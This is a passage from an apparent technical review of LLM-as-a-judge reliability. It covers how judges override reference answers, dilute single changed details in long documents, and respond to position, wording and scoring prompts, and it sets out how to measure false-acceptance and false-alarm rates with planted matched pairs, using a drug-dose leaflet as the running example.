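| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned answers | 65.4 | 11.8 |

An explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge reduced the problem, but most of it remained. Reasoning reduced errors on plausible swaps and increased them on random ones in three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had rejected the reference. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge noted that the answer repeated "the incorrect entity" and marked the answer wrong.

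It is debatable whether a judge is wrong to override the reference. A teacher with an obviously wrong answer key might want the grader to object. But a verdict of "incorrect" doesn't tell the user that the key is the problem, and anyone who uses references to record new or local facts needs the judge to follow those references.

Suppose adults usually take 50 mg of a drug, but the approved leaflet gives 5 mg because it is for patients over 65. A judge that has learned the usual dose might accept a candidate that says "50 mg" and reject one that correctly says "5 mg". Changed doses are usually plausible, so the lower error rates for plausible swaps are more relevant here. The risk may be lower still when the prompt asks whether two texts agree, because the word "correct" in the prompts that Lee and colleagues used may lead the judge to consider what is true. They tested only question answering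 and give no separate results for numbers, so how often this happens with a changed dose is unknown.

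## How document length, position and the scoring prompt change the score

The text in the dosing example is one sentence long, but a real leaflet has many more. A judge that scores overall similarity can detect the wrong dose and still give a high score because the other sentences are correct. Aksoy and colleagues measured this effect with documents of 1 to 19 sentences from English Wikipedia. A program changed one sentence in each document, and seven judges scored the original against the altered version from 0 to 100.

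### The 4,200 settings

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemma 4 | 7 |
| Change | An inserted "not", an and/or swap, a replaced name | 3 |
| Surrounding text | The article's own sentences, or sentences from a random other article | 2 |
| Position | 0 to 9 sentences before the altered one and 0 to 9 after it | 100 |

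The factorial design tests every combination of these values, for a total of 7 × 3 × 2 × 100 = 4,200 settings. Comparing two settings that differ in only one factor isolates that factor's effect. For example, the same negated sentence can be compared in its original article and in a different one.

The program adds "not" to the main verb, and "did" where needed, so "published" becomes "did not publish". It skips sentences that already contain a negation. The and/or swap changes each "and" to "or" and each "or" to "and". For the third change, the program replaces a name with another of the same kind from the same article, which in one example makes Cleopatra the founder of her own dynasty.

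Each setting covers at least 100 documents. Aksoy and colleagues kept adding documents until the average score had moved by no more than one point over the last ten documents. The experiment produced at least 420,000 scores. They used only articles that allowed all three changes, so differences between the articles don't explain a gap between the "not" and "or" scores.

The design ties document length to the position of the altered sentence. That sentence has at most nine others on each side, so it can come first or last only in documents of ten sentences or fewer, and in a 19-sentence document it is always the tenth. The results for the longest documents therefore cover only changes near the middle.

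### Dilution

If a document has k sentences and one of them changes, the unchanged share is (k − 1)/k. Aksoy and colleagues use this share as a reference line:

score = 100(k − 1)/k.

The line gives a score of 0 for a document of one sentence, 80 for five sentences and 94.7 for nineteen. A judge that follows it is in effect scoring the altered sentence 0 and every other sentence 100, then taking the average.

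When the whole document was one sentence, the judges gave its negation some credit, with average scores ranging from 18 to 52 depending on the judge. That is reasonable under the rubric, which reserves its lowest band for documents with fundamentally different subject matter or ideas, because a sentence and its negation are about the same subject.

Suppose a judge scores a document of k sentences by averaging the scores of its sentences. If it gives the one altered sentence s points and every other sentence 100, the document scores 100 − (100 − s)/k. For the same s, a longer document therefore scores closer to 100.

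| Sentences | Reference line | s = 18 | s = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 52 |
| 5 | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| 19 | 95 | 96 | 97 |

Once the document reaches nineteen sentences, the harshest and most lenient judges' scores for it would be less than two points apart, although their scores for the sentence itself were 34 points apart. The same averaging would raise the document's score past a threshold of 90 at ten sentences on the reference line, at nine if s = 18, and at five if s = 52.

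Some judges clearly don't average like this. In documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. The reference line for these lengths runs from 93 to 95, so GPT-4o usually took off more than the negated sentence's share of the document.

All of those document pairs differ in a critical detail, so a user who treats a score of 90 or more as "equivalent" would wrongly accept 99% of them with one judge and 16% with the other. The same threshold would look safe in a trial on single sentences, where even the most lenient judge gave an average score of 52.

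The main experiment has no meaning-preserving controls, so it can't show whether GPT-4o also marks down harmless changes, or whether it reads more carefully than the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are also defensible under the rubric, whose top band (76–100) covers documents with "nearly identical or identical" meaning. A nineteen-sentence document with one reversed fact arguably belongs in that band.

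Scores also vary between runs, so raising the threshold to 97 or 98 may not be enough. The experiment happened to test this variation. A one-sentence document has no surrounding text, so the judges received identical inputs in the "own article" and "random article" settings for the "not" and and/or changes. Depending on the judge, the two runs gave the same score for 19% to 70% of pairs, and the average difference was between 2.5 and 10.8 points. Under simple averaging, a negated sentence lowers a 19-sentence document's score by only about 3 to 5 points. The noise may well be smaller near the top of the scale, where scores have less room to vary, but Aksoy and colleagues could check it only on single sentences.

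### Recipes, ledgers and other working documents

Wikipedia articles with one planted change are simpler than the documents people revise in practice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had language models edit real documents from 52 fields, such as recipes, accounting ledgers and subtitles, and then undo the edits. A perfect model would return the original document, but the models often left errors behind. Most originals were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

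To score the damage, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field. The recipe program extracts ingredients, quantities and steps, so it penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g of butter and accepts 0.2 kg in place of 200 g. They then checked whether a general-purpose method could replace these programs. GPT-5.4, asked to rate equivalence from 0 to 100, had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the programs' scores on 9,851 pairs. (A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put all the pairs in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

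Many of those pairs were easy because the returned document was much too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 pairs of similar length, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.474. Simple measures of shared characters and words reached about 0.40 on the same pairs, only modestly lower. LLM judges also tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained consequential errors, as dilution would cause them to.

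The evidence on dilution is indirect, though, because these documents contain several errors at once and the comparison doesn't vary length while holding the error fixed. The programs are also an imperfect standard, since someone had to decide that ingredients count for 40% of a recipe's score.

Length does not hurt every kind of judging. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges at each length. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of the datasets, including one that tests correctness, but the paper rejects "longer is worse" as a general rule. Dilution is a narrower claim about judges that score a whole document as it grows around a fixed error. It doesn't cover a judge asked which of two essays is better.

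### An early change costs more

Aksoy and colleagues also compared the scores for changes at mirror-image positions, such as the first and last sentences of a document. If changing the first sentence gave a score of 80 and changing the last gave 88, the early change would have lowered the score by 8 points more. A judge's early-position bias is the average of these differences over all mirror-image pairs.

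Judges tended to lower the score more when the change came early in the document. The first version of the study, from April 2026, tested five older judges. When the surrounding text came from the same article, GPT-4o's bias was roughly eight to ten times as large as Claude Sonnet 4's, while GPT-5.1 penalised later changes more, so language models don't inevitably penalise early changes more. Unrelated surrounding text increased the early penalty for the other judges and made GPT-5.1 penalise early changes more too.

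For a leaflet, this would mean that a wrong dose in the opening line lowers the score more than a reversed warning at the end, regardless of which error is more dangerous to the patient. The study doesn't establish why. The opening may set the judge's assessment, which later text then changes too little, or the cause may be how attention works over long inputs.

An error's position can affect whether a model finds it differently from how heavily a model penalises it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models searching financial documents for errors did best on those near the end, next best on those near the beginning and worst on those in the middle. That test counts the errors a model finds, while Aksoy's judges compare two versions and give a score. A user who switches a judge between these tasks can't assume it will be weakest on the same part of the document.

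### "Not", names and and/or

All seven judges gave the lowest scores to documents with an inserted "not", higher scores to those with a replaced name, and the highest to those with an and/or swap.

This order makes some sense, because an inserted "not" usually reverses a sentence's main claim, while changing "and" to "or" often only weakens it. For example, if she wrote and directed the film, it is still true that she wrote or directed it. In other sentences the swap produces an odd phrase such as "between Paris or London", which a reader would silently correct. But the lenient average doesn't show whether the judges would recognise a swap that matters, such as one in a contract.

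The low scores for negation are also weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because a judge could lower its score just because "not" was added. The study can't rule this out, since it has no edits that add "not" without changing the meaning.

It also has no dedicated test of numbers. The name-replacement program can pick a date to replace, so some pairs probably differ in a year, but these are mixed in with pairs that differ in a person, place or language. The program also mislabels some phrases, and in one example it labels "the Ptolemaic dynasty" as a date. A judge's average for replaced names therefore doesn't show how it would score 50 mg against 5 mg.

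In the April version the order was reversed, with all five judges most lenient towards negation and harshest towards and/or swaps. Aksoy and colleagues suggested then that a negated sentence scores well because it keeps nearly all of its wording. The change of judges can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4o is in both versions, though in different releases. The method also changed. The earlier program put "not" straight after the main verb, which can produce phrases like "published not", and the earlier study did not ensure that all three changes used the same articles. The revised order comes from the better design, but the order reversed even though all the judges within each version agreed, which is a reason to repeat the test before relying on the result.

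### Related and unrelated surroundings

Suppose the altered sentence says that Chicago's O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway. The rest of its original article may describe O'Hare as a major hub, but if the sentence is placed in an article about the film *Goodfellas*, nothing else there bears on the claim. Aksoy and colleagues give two accounts of how the surrounding text should affect the score, which predict opposite results.

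| Account | What related text does | Predicted effect of unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | It conflicts with the altered sentence and makes the change more damaging | Higher scores |
| Interpretive frame | It supplies a coherent story, so the judge can dismiss the change as a small anomaly | Lower scores |

The second account has some support from psychology, since readers often overlook a wrong word in an otherwise coherent passage. But in the revised experiment, scores were higher when the surrounding text was unrelated, as the contradiction account predicts.

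That doesn't prove that the judges detected any contradictions. Under the rubric, they score whether two documents convey the same core idea, and a stray sentence about airports has little to do with the core idea of an article about *Goodfellas*. A judge could take off fewer points for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, one could compare altered sentences that contradict the rest of their own article with altered sentences that don't.

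This result changed between versions too. In April, all five judges gave lower average scores with unrelated text, and their scores split between very high and very low, which favoured the interpretive frame. The judges, the negations and the selection of articles have all changed since then, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the result.

If the contradiction account is right, a judge is more likely to catch a changed dose when the leaflet gives the original dose elsewhere, because the two conflict. If the dose appears only once, there is no such conflict to detect. Changes may also be harder to catch in leaflets and contracts than in encyclopedia articles, because leaflets and contracts contain many self-contained instructions that appear only once.

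### Four prompts for the same documents

All seven judges used the same rubric, which described four bands. To test how much the scores depended on the rubric, Aksoy and colleagues ran three alternatives with Gemma 4 on the same documents, positions and changes.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Mean score with a negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | A score from 0 to 100, with four described bands | 81 |
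| No bands | The same definition of similarity and the same range, without descriptions | 91 |
| STS | A score from 0 to 100, divided into the six STS levels | 64 |
| Triples | A list of facts from each document, which a program then compares | See below |

Removing the descriptions raised the average score by 10 points, and using the STS levels lowered it by 17. With the same model and documents, a threshold of 80 would be just below the average under the first prompt and far above it under the third.

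Much of Gemma's drop from 81 to 64 under the STS prompt could come from the two prompts assigning different scores to the same judgement, rather than from Gemma finding more errors. A reversed fact fits STS level 3, which spans 50–66 in that prompt. Under the original rubric, the same judgement could count as "nearly identical", which starts at 76.

With the STS prompt, Gemma still scored 75% of and/or swaps at 84 or above, the level for documents that are "completely equivalent, as they mean the same thing", even though the rubric had lower levels with suitable descriptions. Some of those swaps may be harmless in practice, but three-quarters is a lot for a level that allows no difference in meaning.

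These results come from one model. Other studies suggest that the effect of the scale is more general, although none of them compares texts that differ in only one detail. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted the scores to a common 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 for a 0–5 scale, 93.3 for a 0–100 scale and 88.3 for a scale from 0.3 to 0.7.

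Average scores don't show all the movement in individual scores. Switching the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 5.0% of scores by more than ten points on one set of maths answers, and 24.2% on a test of following instructions. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this, but it can hardly explain the result for the strangest scale Kim and colleagues tried, 6.2 to 7.2, where 81.5% of scores moved by more than ten points. On the equally narrow scale from 1 to 2, only 14.2% did.

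*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on six benchmarks and found the closest agreement on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on 0–10. This supports using 0–5 to grade essays or chat replies. The finding is less helpful for texts that differ in a dose, because human raters also give generous similarity scores to pairs with a reversed fact.

Judges can also fail to follow the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversation or the response. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and people checked them only informally, so some of the failures may come from bad reversals. Even so, adding "treat any changed dose as a different meaning"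 to a prompt does not guarantee that the judge will apply it.

### Why identical documents scored 58

The fourth prompt tries to avoid the overall impression altogether. Gemma reads one document at a time and lists its facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Caesar; was; Roman general). A program strips out capitals, accents, punctuation and leading articles, and reduces the words of each relation to their dictionary forms. It then compares the two sets of triples, A and B:

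score = 100 × |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

The numerator counts the triples that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts the distinct triples in either. This is attractive in principle because a user could see exactly which fact had changed.

Aksoy and colleagues checked all four prompts by comparing documents with themselves. Identical documents should score 100, but with triples they averaged 58.

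The two lists come from separate calls to the model, and the program accepts only exact matches. From the dosing advice, one call might produce (patients over 65; should take; 5 mg of the drug) and the next (patients; should take; 5 mg). Both are sensible readings of the same sentence, but the program counts them as different facts. Each mismatch lowers the score in two ways, because it removes a shared triple and adds one to the total number of distinct triples. Two lists of 20 triples with 15 in common score only 100 × 15 ÷ 25 = 60.

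Inconsistent extraction lowered the scores of identical documents by 42 points on average, enough to hide a real change. With perfect extraction, one altered triple out of 20 would lower the score by only 10 points, to 100 × 19 ÷ 21 = 90. Even then, dilution would remain, because the loss from one altered triple shrinks as the list grows.

Extraction can be more consistent than this. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same piece of model reasoning and also counted only exact matches. The average overlap by the same formula was 0.89 for Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2. Step-by-step reasoning may be easier to divide into standard claims than encyclopedia prose. Even an overlap of 0.89 would give identical texts a score of 89, slightly below what one changed fact in 20 should produce.

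Lowering a model's temperature, the usual control on its randomness, may not be enough to make its output repeatable. At zero, the model should always pick its most probable next token. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), a study of pharmaceutical documents, extracted named items from one document four times. The two runs at the default temperature found 94 and 91 items, and the two at zero found 83 and 86. Four runs are too few to show whether the lower temperature helped, but the output still varied at zero.

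The other obvious fix is to match triples more loosely. *TRIAGE* (2026), a toolkit for checking extracted facts, calls exact matching "too strict for LLM outputs" and includes the cosine between triples in its measure of how well they match. This would probably count many of the harmless mismatches as matches. But it would also bring back the weakness of text encoders, which would probably give (patients; should take; 5 mg) and (patients; should take; 50 mg) a very high cosine.

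## Measuring a judge's error rate with matched pairs

A published error rate describes one judge, with one prompt, on one kind of text. Someone who wants a judge to compare revised leaflets with approved ones, for example, has to measure the rate on leaflets. Collecting real mistakes takes too long. If one pair in twenty contains a critical change, finding 300 such pairs means checking about 6,000 by hand. Planting the changes is quicker, but the test also needs plenty of pairs that the judge should accept.

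### Five candidates for each reference

The references should be a random sample of the texts that the judge will compare. Each reference gets five candidates, shown here for the dosing advice.

| Candidate | Change | Word-overlap F1 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | None | 1.00 | Same |
| Harmless small edit | "once a day" for "once daily" | 0.91 | Same |
| Full rewording | "People older than 65 should get a single 5 mg dose…" | 0.47 | Same |
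| Critical small edit | "50 mg" for "5 mg" | 0.94 | Different |
| Full rewording with the wrong dose | "People older than 65 should get a single 50 mg dose…" | 0.42 | Different |

The score for the identical copy is the highest a user can expect. Any points it loses come from noise or the scoring method, as with the lists of facts that gave identical documents an average of 58. If identical leaflets average 96, a threshold of 97 will reject many of them.

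Running every pair several times shows how stable the verdicts are. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran a judge that picks the better of two answers. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, so a stable total doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. The rate may be lower for leaflets, because comparing two doses leaves less room for doubt than choosing between two good answers.

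If the test included no harmless edits, a judge could catch every wrong dose by rejecting any text that isn't an exact copy. Some of the harmless edits should change only the layout. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges with RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* and found that, on two benchmarks, the judges did worst when only the spacing or indentation had changed.

False alarms are most likely with the full rewording. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, report that automatic factuality metrics are biased against heavily paraphrased texts. In the riddle benchmark *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct, but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. A different solution to a riddle changes more than the wording, so the gap should be smaller for reworded leaflets.

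The last candidate has the same wrong dose as the near-copy, which separates the effect of shared wording from the effect of the error.

### Planting the change and checking it by hand

For each reference, the tester lists the critical details and picks one at random, because picking by eye would favour, for example, a dose in the opening line over an exception near the end. The tester then makes one change of a known type and records the correct verdict before running the judge. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting LLM judges, builds in this practice by specifying, for each type of edit, where it applies, how it should affect the verdict and what validation it needs.

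Two people should then read each pair without knowing how it was made. For leaflets, they can ask whether the two texts would give any patient different instructions. This catches a planned error that is harmless and a supposed paraphrase that drops a condition. If the readers disagree, the tester can drop the pair but should report how many pairs were dropped, because removing disputed pairs makes the test easier.

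People fairly often make a different type of edit from the one they were asked to make. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to put one error into each of a set of news summaries, which produced 889 minimal pairs. For most pairs, the instructions specified one of seven types of error, and the researchers found that 16% of those edits were of a different type. One worker, asked to change the time or place of an event, instead changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million.

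LLM-written edits need more checking for some kinds of text than for others. Dev and colleagues accepted GPT-4o-mini's edits to short responses and essays without corrections. When they used GPT-4o to add violations to records of AI agents at work, a reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 records, mainly because of the model's safety training.

Using a second LLM as the only check is risky because it may miss the same errors as the judge being tested. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text without changing its meaning, pairs an LLM judge with edit distance, the number of characters changed. The edit distance guards against a judge that approves a rewrite only because almost nothing changed, but it can't show whether the few changed characters were in a dose.

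### Random numbers and fluent rewrites

KC's *BabelJudge* adds a random amount to every number, which is easy to automate. But a random change could turn 5 mg into 5.1 mg, which may be within tolerance, or into 912 mg, which a judge might reject as absurd without looking at the reference. Real mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a dose from last year's leaflet, tend to be more plausible.

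An LLM asked for a fluent wrong version may change more than it should, as it did in the radiology test by Pearson and colleagues. Each extra error gives the judge another chance to notice that something is wrong. The instruction can also make the error too obvious. Dev and colleagues ask for a response that clearly breaks the rubric, which tests whether a judge recognises a bad response but is weak evidence of whether it would notice a wrong digit in a good one.

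*BUMP* offers some evidence that errors made by people are harder to catch. Ma and colleagues measured how well twelve automatic metrics separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, using ROC AUC, the chance that a random faithful summary scores higher than a random unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. Most metrics scored 70–84% on summaries that models had written from the same news collection, but only about 50–70% on *BUMP*. But each model-written summary could contain several errors, so the gap may partly reflect the number of errors rather than who made them.

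Some of the edits that were hardest to detect came from workers who could choose any error. One article described thieves who entered a building through a "communal elevator shaft". Eight of the twelve metrics missed a change to "private elevator shaft", while only three missed a change to "communal staircase". The metrics were also worse at detecting errors built from words already in the article. A leaflet test should therefore include some wrong doses copied from elsewhere in the same leaflet, such as the children's dose.

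### Crossing type, length and wording

An average over all the planted changes can hide a serious weakness. A judge might catch every inserted "not" in a single sentence and miss most changed units in a full leaflet. To find out, the test has to cross the type of change with the length of the text and the amount of shared wording:

- a changed value, negation, condition, unit or name
- a single sentence, a paragraph or a full leaflet
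- a near-copy or a full rewording

That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. The same altered sentence should appear at all three lengths, as in the factorial experiment by Aksoy and colleagues, so that a difference between lengths can't come from one length having errors that are easier to detect. The altered sentence's position in the longer texts should vary.

### Two error rates and a ranking

Once the judge has given its verdicts, the two error rates are

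false-acceptance rate = altered pairs accepted ÷ all altered pairs

and

false-alarm rate = same-meaning pairs rejected ÷ all same-meaning pairs.

If the judge gives scores, a third measure compares the paraphrase with the altered text for each reference:

ranking rate = references whose paraphrase scores higher than the altered text ÷ all references.

A tie counts as a failure here, but reporting ties separately is useful because judges that give round numbers produce many of them. Outputs that the program can't read also need their own count, because leaving them out could make the judge look better or worse than it is.

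A judge with a perfect ranking rate may still have no threshold that separates correct paraphrases from altered texts. Suppose it gives one leaflet's paraphrase 98 and its altered text 94, and another leaflet's paraphrase 88 and its altered text 84. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 90 accepts the first leaflet's altered text and rejects the second leaflet's correct paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to accept both paraphrases also accepts the altered text that scored 94.

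This happened with the metrics in *BUMP*. BARTScore, which rates a summary by how probable a language model finds it, gave the original summary the higher score in 91.9% of the pairs with a specified type of error. On the same pairs, its ROC AUC was only 60.1%. Much of its success at ranking might not come from detecting the errors, because people's edits tended to make the summaries less probable. *BUMP* has no harmless edits, so it can't show whether BARTScore would have given those lower scores too.

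### How 96.15% accuracy can hide missed changes

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, of which 5% contain a critical change. It accepts 20% of the changed pairs and rejects 3% of the rest. On average, the results look like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical change | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Same meaning | 921.5 | 28.5 | 950 |
| **Total** | 931.5 | 68.5 | 1,000 |

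The accuracy is high, at (40 + 921.5) ÷ 1,000 = 96.15%, even though the judge accepts one critical change in five. A judge that accepted everything would score 95%. If the false-acceptance rate doubled to 40%, accuracy would fall by just one percentage point, to 95.15%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. If half of the pairs contained a critical change, a judge with the same two error rates would be 88.5% accurate. A planted test should therefore report the error rates separately, so that users can combine them with an estimate of how common critical changes are in practice.

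*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a judge whose errors were nearly all false acceptances. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims to decide whether each claim was present. Where a claim was missing, the answer often contained a similar sentence that asserted something else. Haiku was wrong on only 4.72% of its verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

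### No misses in 300 pairs

A judge that catches every change in a small test may still miss some in use. If its true false-acceptance rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent altered pairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The bound is therefore about 3/n.

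| Altered pairs, no misses | 95% upper bound on the false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

It takes about 300 altered pairs without a miss to support a claim that a judge misses fewer than 1% of changes. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 pairs. Dev and colleagues used only ten samples per test on three of their four benchmarks, partly to limit costs. Ten samples can expose a very poor judge, but a judge that misses a quarter of all changes could still get all ten pairs right.

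Each claimed error rate needs enough pairs of its own. If 300 pairs are spread evenly over five types of change, each type has only 60, and zero errors on those 60 supports a claim of "below 5%" for that type. Supporting "below 1%" for all 30 combinations would take 9,000 altered pairs. A hospital would probably do better to concentrate on the combinations it worries about most, such as changed doses in full leaflets, and accept wider bounds on the rest.

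The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same leaflet. In the worst case, the judge catches either every change in a leaflet or none. Then 300 pairs from 30 leaflets carry no more information than 30 pairs, and the bound is about 10%.

Zhu allowed for this clustering by resampling whole questions and got a 95% interval of 5.5% to 15.5% for Haiku's false acceptance rate. Treating the roughly 800 missing claims as independent would have given about 8% to 13%. Five of the 130 checklist claims accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a tester should also check which claims the errors involve.

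A user who tries several prompts or thresholds needs to measure the chosen one's error rate on new pairs. Its error rate on the pairs used to choose it may be low partly by chance.

### Tests with several levels of error

Some tests plant several errors in a text and check whether the score falls as more are added. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) put one, two or three errors into reference summaries and tested ten metrics on them. They wanted a metric to have clear upper and lower bounds, fall as errors increase, respond to different types of error, work across subjects and agree with people. On some one-sentence news summaries, the score from ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, instead rose slightly as errors were added.

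AdvFact (2021) instead organises its tests by type of error. It has 24 diagnostic sets, each built through targeted changes, and the paper tests six leading fact-checking models on them.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, extended the graded approach to LLM judges. In experiments from 2025, they took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and made five versions of each answer, labelled A0 to A4. A0 is a correct paraphrase. To make A1 to A4, a program finds phrases that are likely to state facts, leaves out those that share words with the question, and has an LLM rank the rest by importance. The program divides the top-ranked phrases into four groups, and an LLM falsifies one group in A1, two in A2, three in A3 and all four in A4.

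To validate the method, two evaluators compared its output for 20 questions with versions written by a human expert, without knowing which was which. They judged 80 pairs, excluding A0. For 32 of these, both evaluators rated both versions good. When they had a preference, they chose the automatic version slightly more often. They agreed with each other barely more often than chance (kappa 0.113). They judged whether each answer matched its intended level of error, which is a looser check than confirming that every edit changed the meaning.

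Some of the edits would fail that stricter check. In an answer about tied votes in the US Senate, one of the changes at A1 replaced "a total of 264 times" with "approximately 264 times", which is still true. In another answer, the text at A1 credits a song to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still says that Foster composed it, so a judge could spot the contradiction without a reference.

Gharsallah and colleagues then compared three ways of scoring the answers. Six open models, used as LLM judges, scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a reference. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, uses an LLM to split the answer and the reference into single claims and check which claims the other text supports, then combines the results into an F1 score. The third method also splits the texts with an LLM, but compares the claims with a small model trained on entailment.

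| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| LLM and entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| LLM and entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line as the level of error rises, and Kendall's measures how well they preserve the order of the levels. For both, −1 is the best possible result. The comparison with RAGAS is not entirely fair, because none of the judges used GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B allows a better comparison because it was used in both roles. It scored −0.74 and −0.86 as a judge, and −0.83 and −0.94 when it only split the texts for the entailment model.

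### Does tracking the amount of error mean catching one?

These correlations reward a score that falls steadily, whereas a test of equivalence needs a score that drops at the first critical error. Three imaginary scorers show the difference:

| Scorer | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Pearson | Wrong answers accepted at a threshold of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects any error | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | None |
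| Falls in proportion | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | −1.00 | None |
| Barely reacts | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | −1.00 | All |

The first scorer is ideal for checking leaflets, yet it gets a worse correlation than the third, which accepts every wrong answer. The first scorer's correlation of −0.71 is within the range of the six LLM judges. The judges' lower correlations are therefore weak evidence that they are bad at catching errors, though they may still be bad at it.

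BERTScore resembled the third scorer in *GO FIGURE*. It had a correlation of −1.00 with the number of wrong names and other entities in one-sentence news summaries, but its average fell only from 83.76 for the original summaries to 83.53 with one error and 83.21 with three. Even an unrelated summary scored 80.08. Gabriel and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages, which hide the variation between summaries. The 0.23-point drop from one error would be very hard to use as a warning for a single text.

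Claim-based methods such as RAGAS can also dilute a single error, because their scores follow the share of correct claims. This suits a test that falsifies a similar share of the facts at each level, but a leaflet with 100 claims and one wrong dose would still get an F1 score of about 0.99.

The EURECOM answers could still help estimate a method's error rates. For any threshold, the share of A1 answers that pass would estimate how often the method accepts the smallest planted amount of error, and the share of A0 answers that fail would estimate how often it raises a false alarm. The study reports neither share. Even A1 answers often contain more than one error. For example, one about Korea changes both the length of the Japanese occupation and the line of division. Measuring how often a method accepts a single error would require an extra level between A0 and A1, with exactly one fact changed.

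## Checks that catch a changed detail

Making a judge list the details may help it notice a changed dose. If it notices the change but still gives the text 9 out of 10, a rule that lets one wrong detail override the score corrects this. Most of the evidence for such checks comes from related tasks, such as comparing a clinical note with the transcript of a consultation, so it gives only a rough idea of how much they would help with near-identical texts.

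### Listing the details before the verdict

The cheapest check changes only the prompt. The judge copies every value, negation and condition from both texts, compares them one by one, and gives its verdict last. For the "50 mg" text, the list should look like this:

| Detail | Reference | Candidate | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Patients over 65 | Patients over 65 | Yes |
| Instruction | Should take | Should take | Yes |
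| Dose | 5 mg | 50 mg | No |
| Frequency | Once daily | Once daily | Yes |
| Exception | Unless they have kidney disease | Unless they have kidney disease | Yes |

The judge needs enough tokens to write the list. Fox and colleagues prompted a judge to list the facts in a transcript and look for each one in the clinical note. With reasoning switched off and answers capped at 1,024 tokens, the judge scored notes with an added or altered fact below the intact version in 86.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. With high reasoning effort and a cap of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt raised this rate to 97.8%. The improvement may not come entirely from the list, though. On omissions, extra reasoning raised the rate from 57.0% to 67.0% with a plain scoring prompt, nearly as large a gain as with the listing prompt (54.6% to 66.9%).

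Telling the judge which kinds of error to look for can also help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for labelling errors in written reasoning. A prompt that listed the error types raised the share of omissions caught by 48 percentage points over a generic prompt, without increasing false alarms. A third prompt, aimed at omissions, raised that share by another 11 points, but it also raised false alarms from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at finding contradictions. A prompt that warned only about doses might have similar side effects.

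A prompt can also raise detection just by making the judge reject more texts. When Fox and colleagues added an instruction to check completeness, the judge caught 96.8% of errors in a set of physician-labelled texts, up from 87.8%, but its false alarm rate rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. With the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, the judge caught the same share of errors with either prompt.

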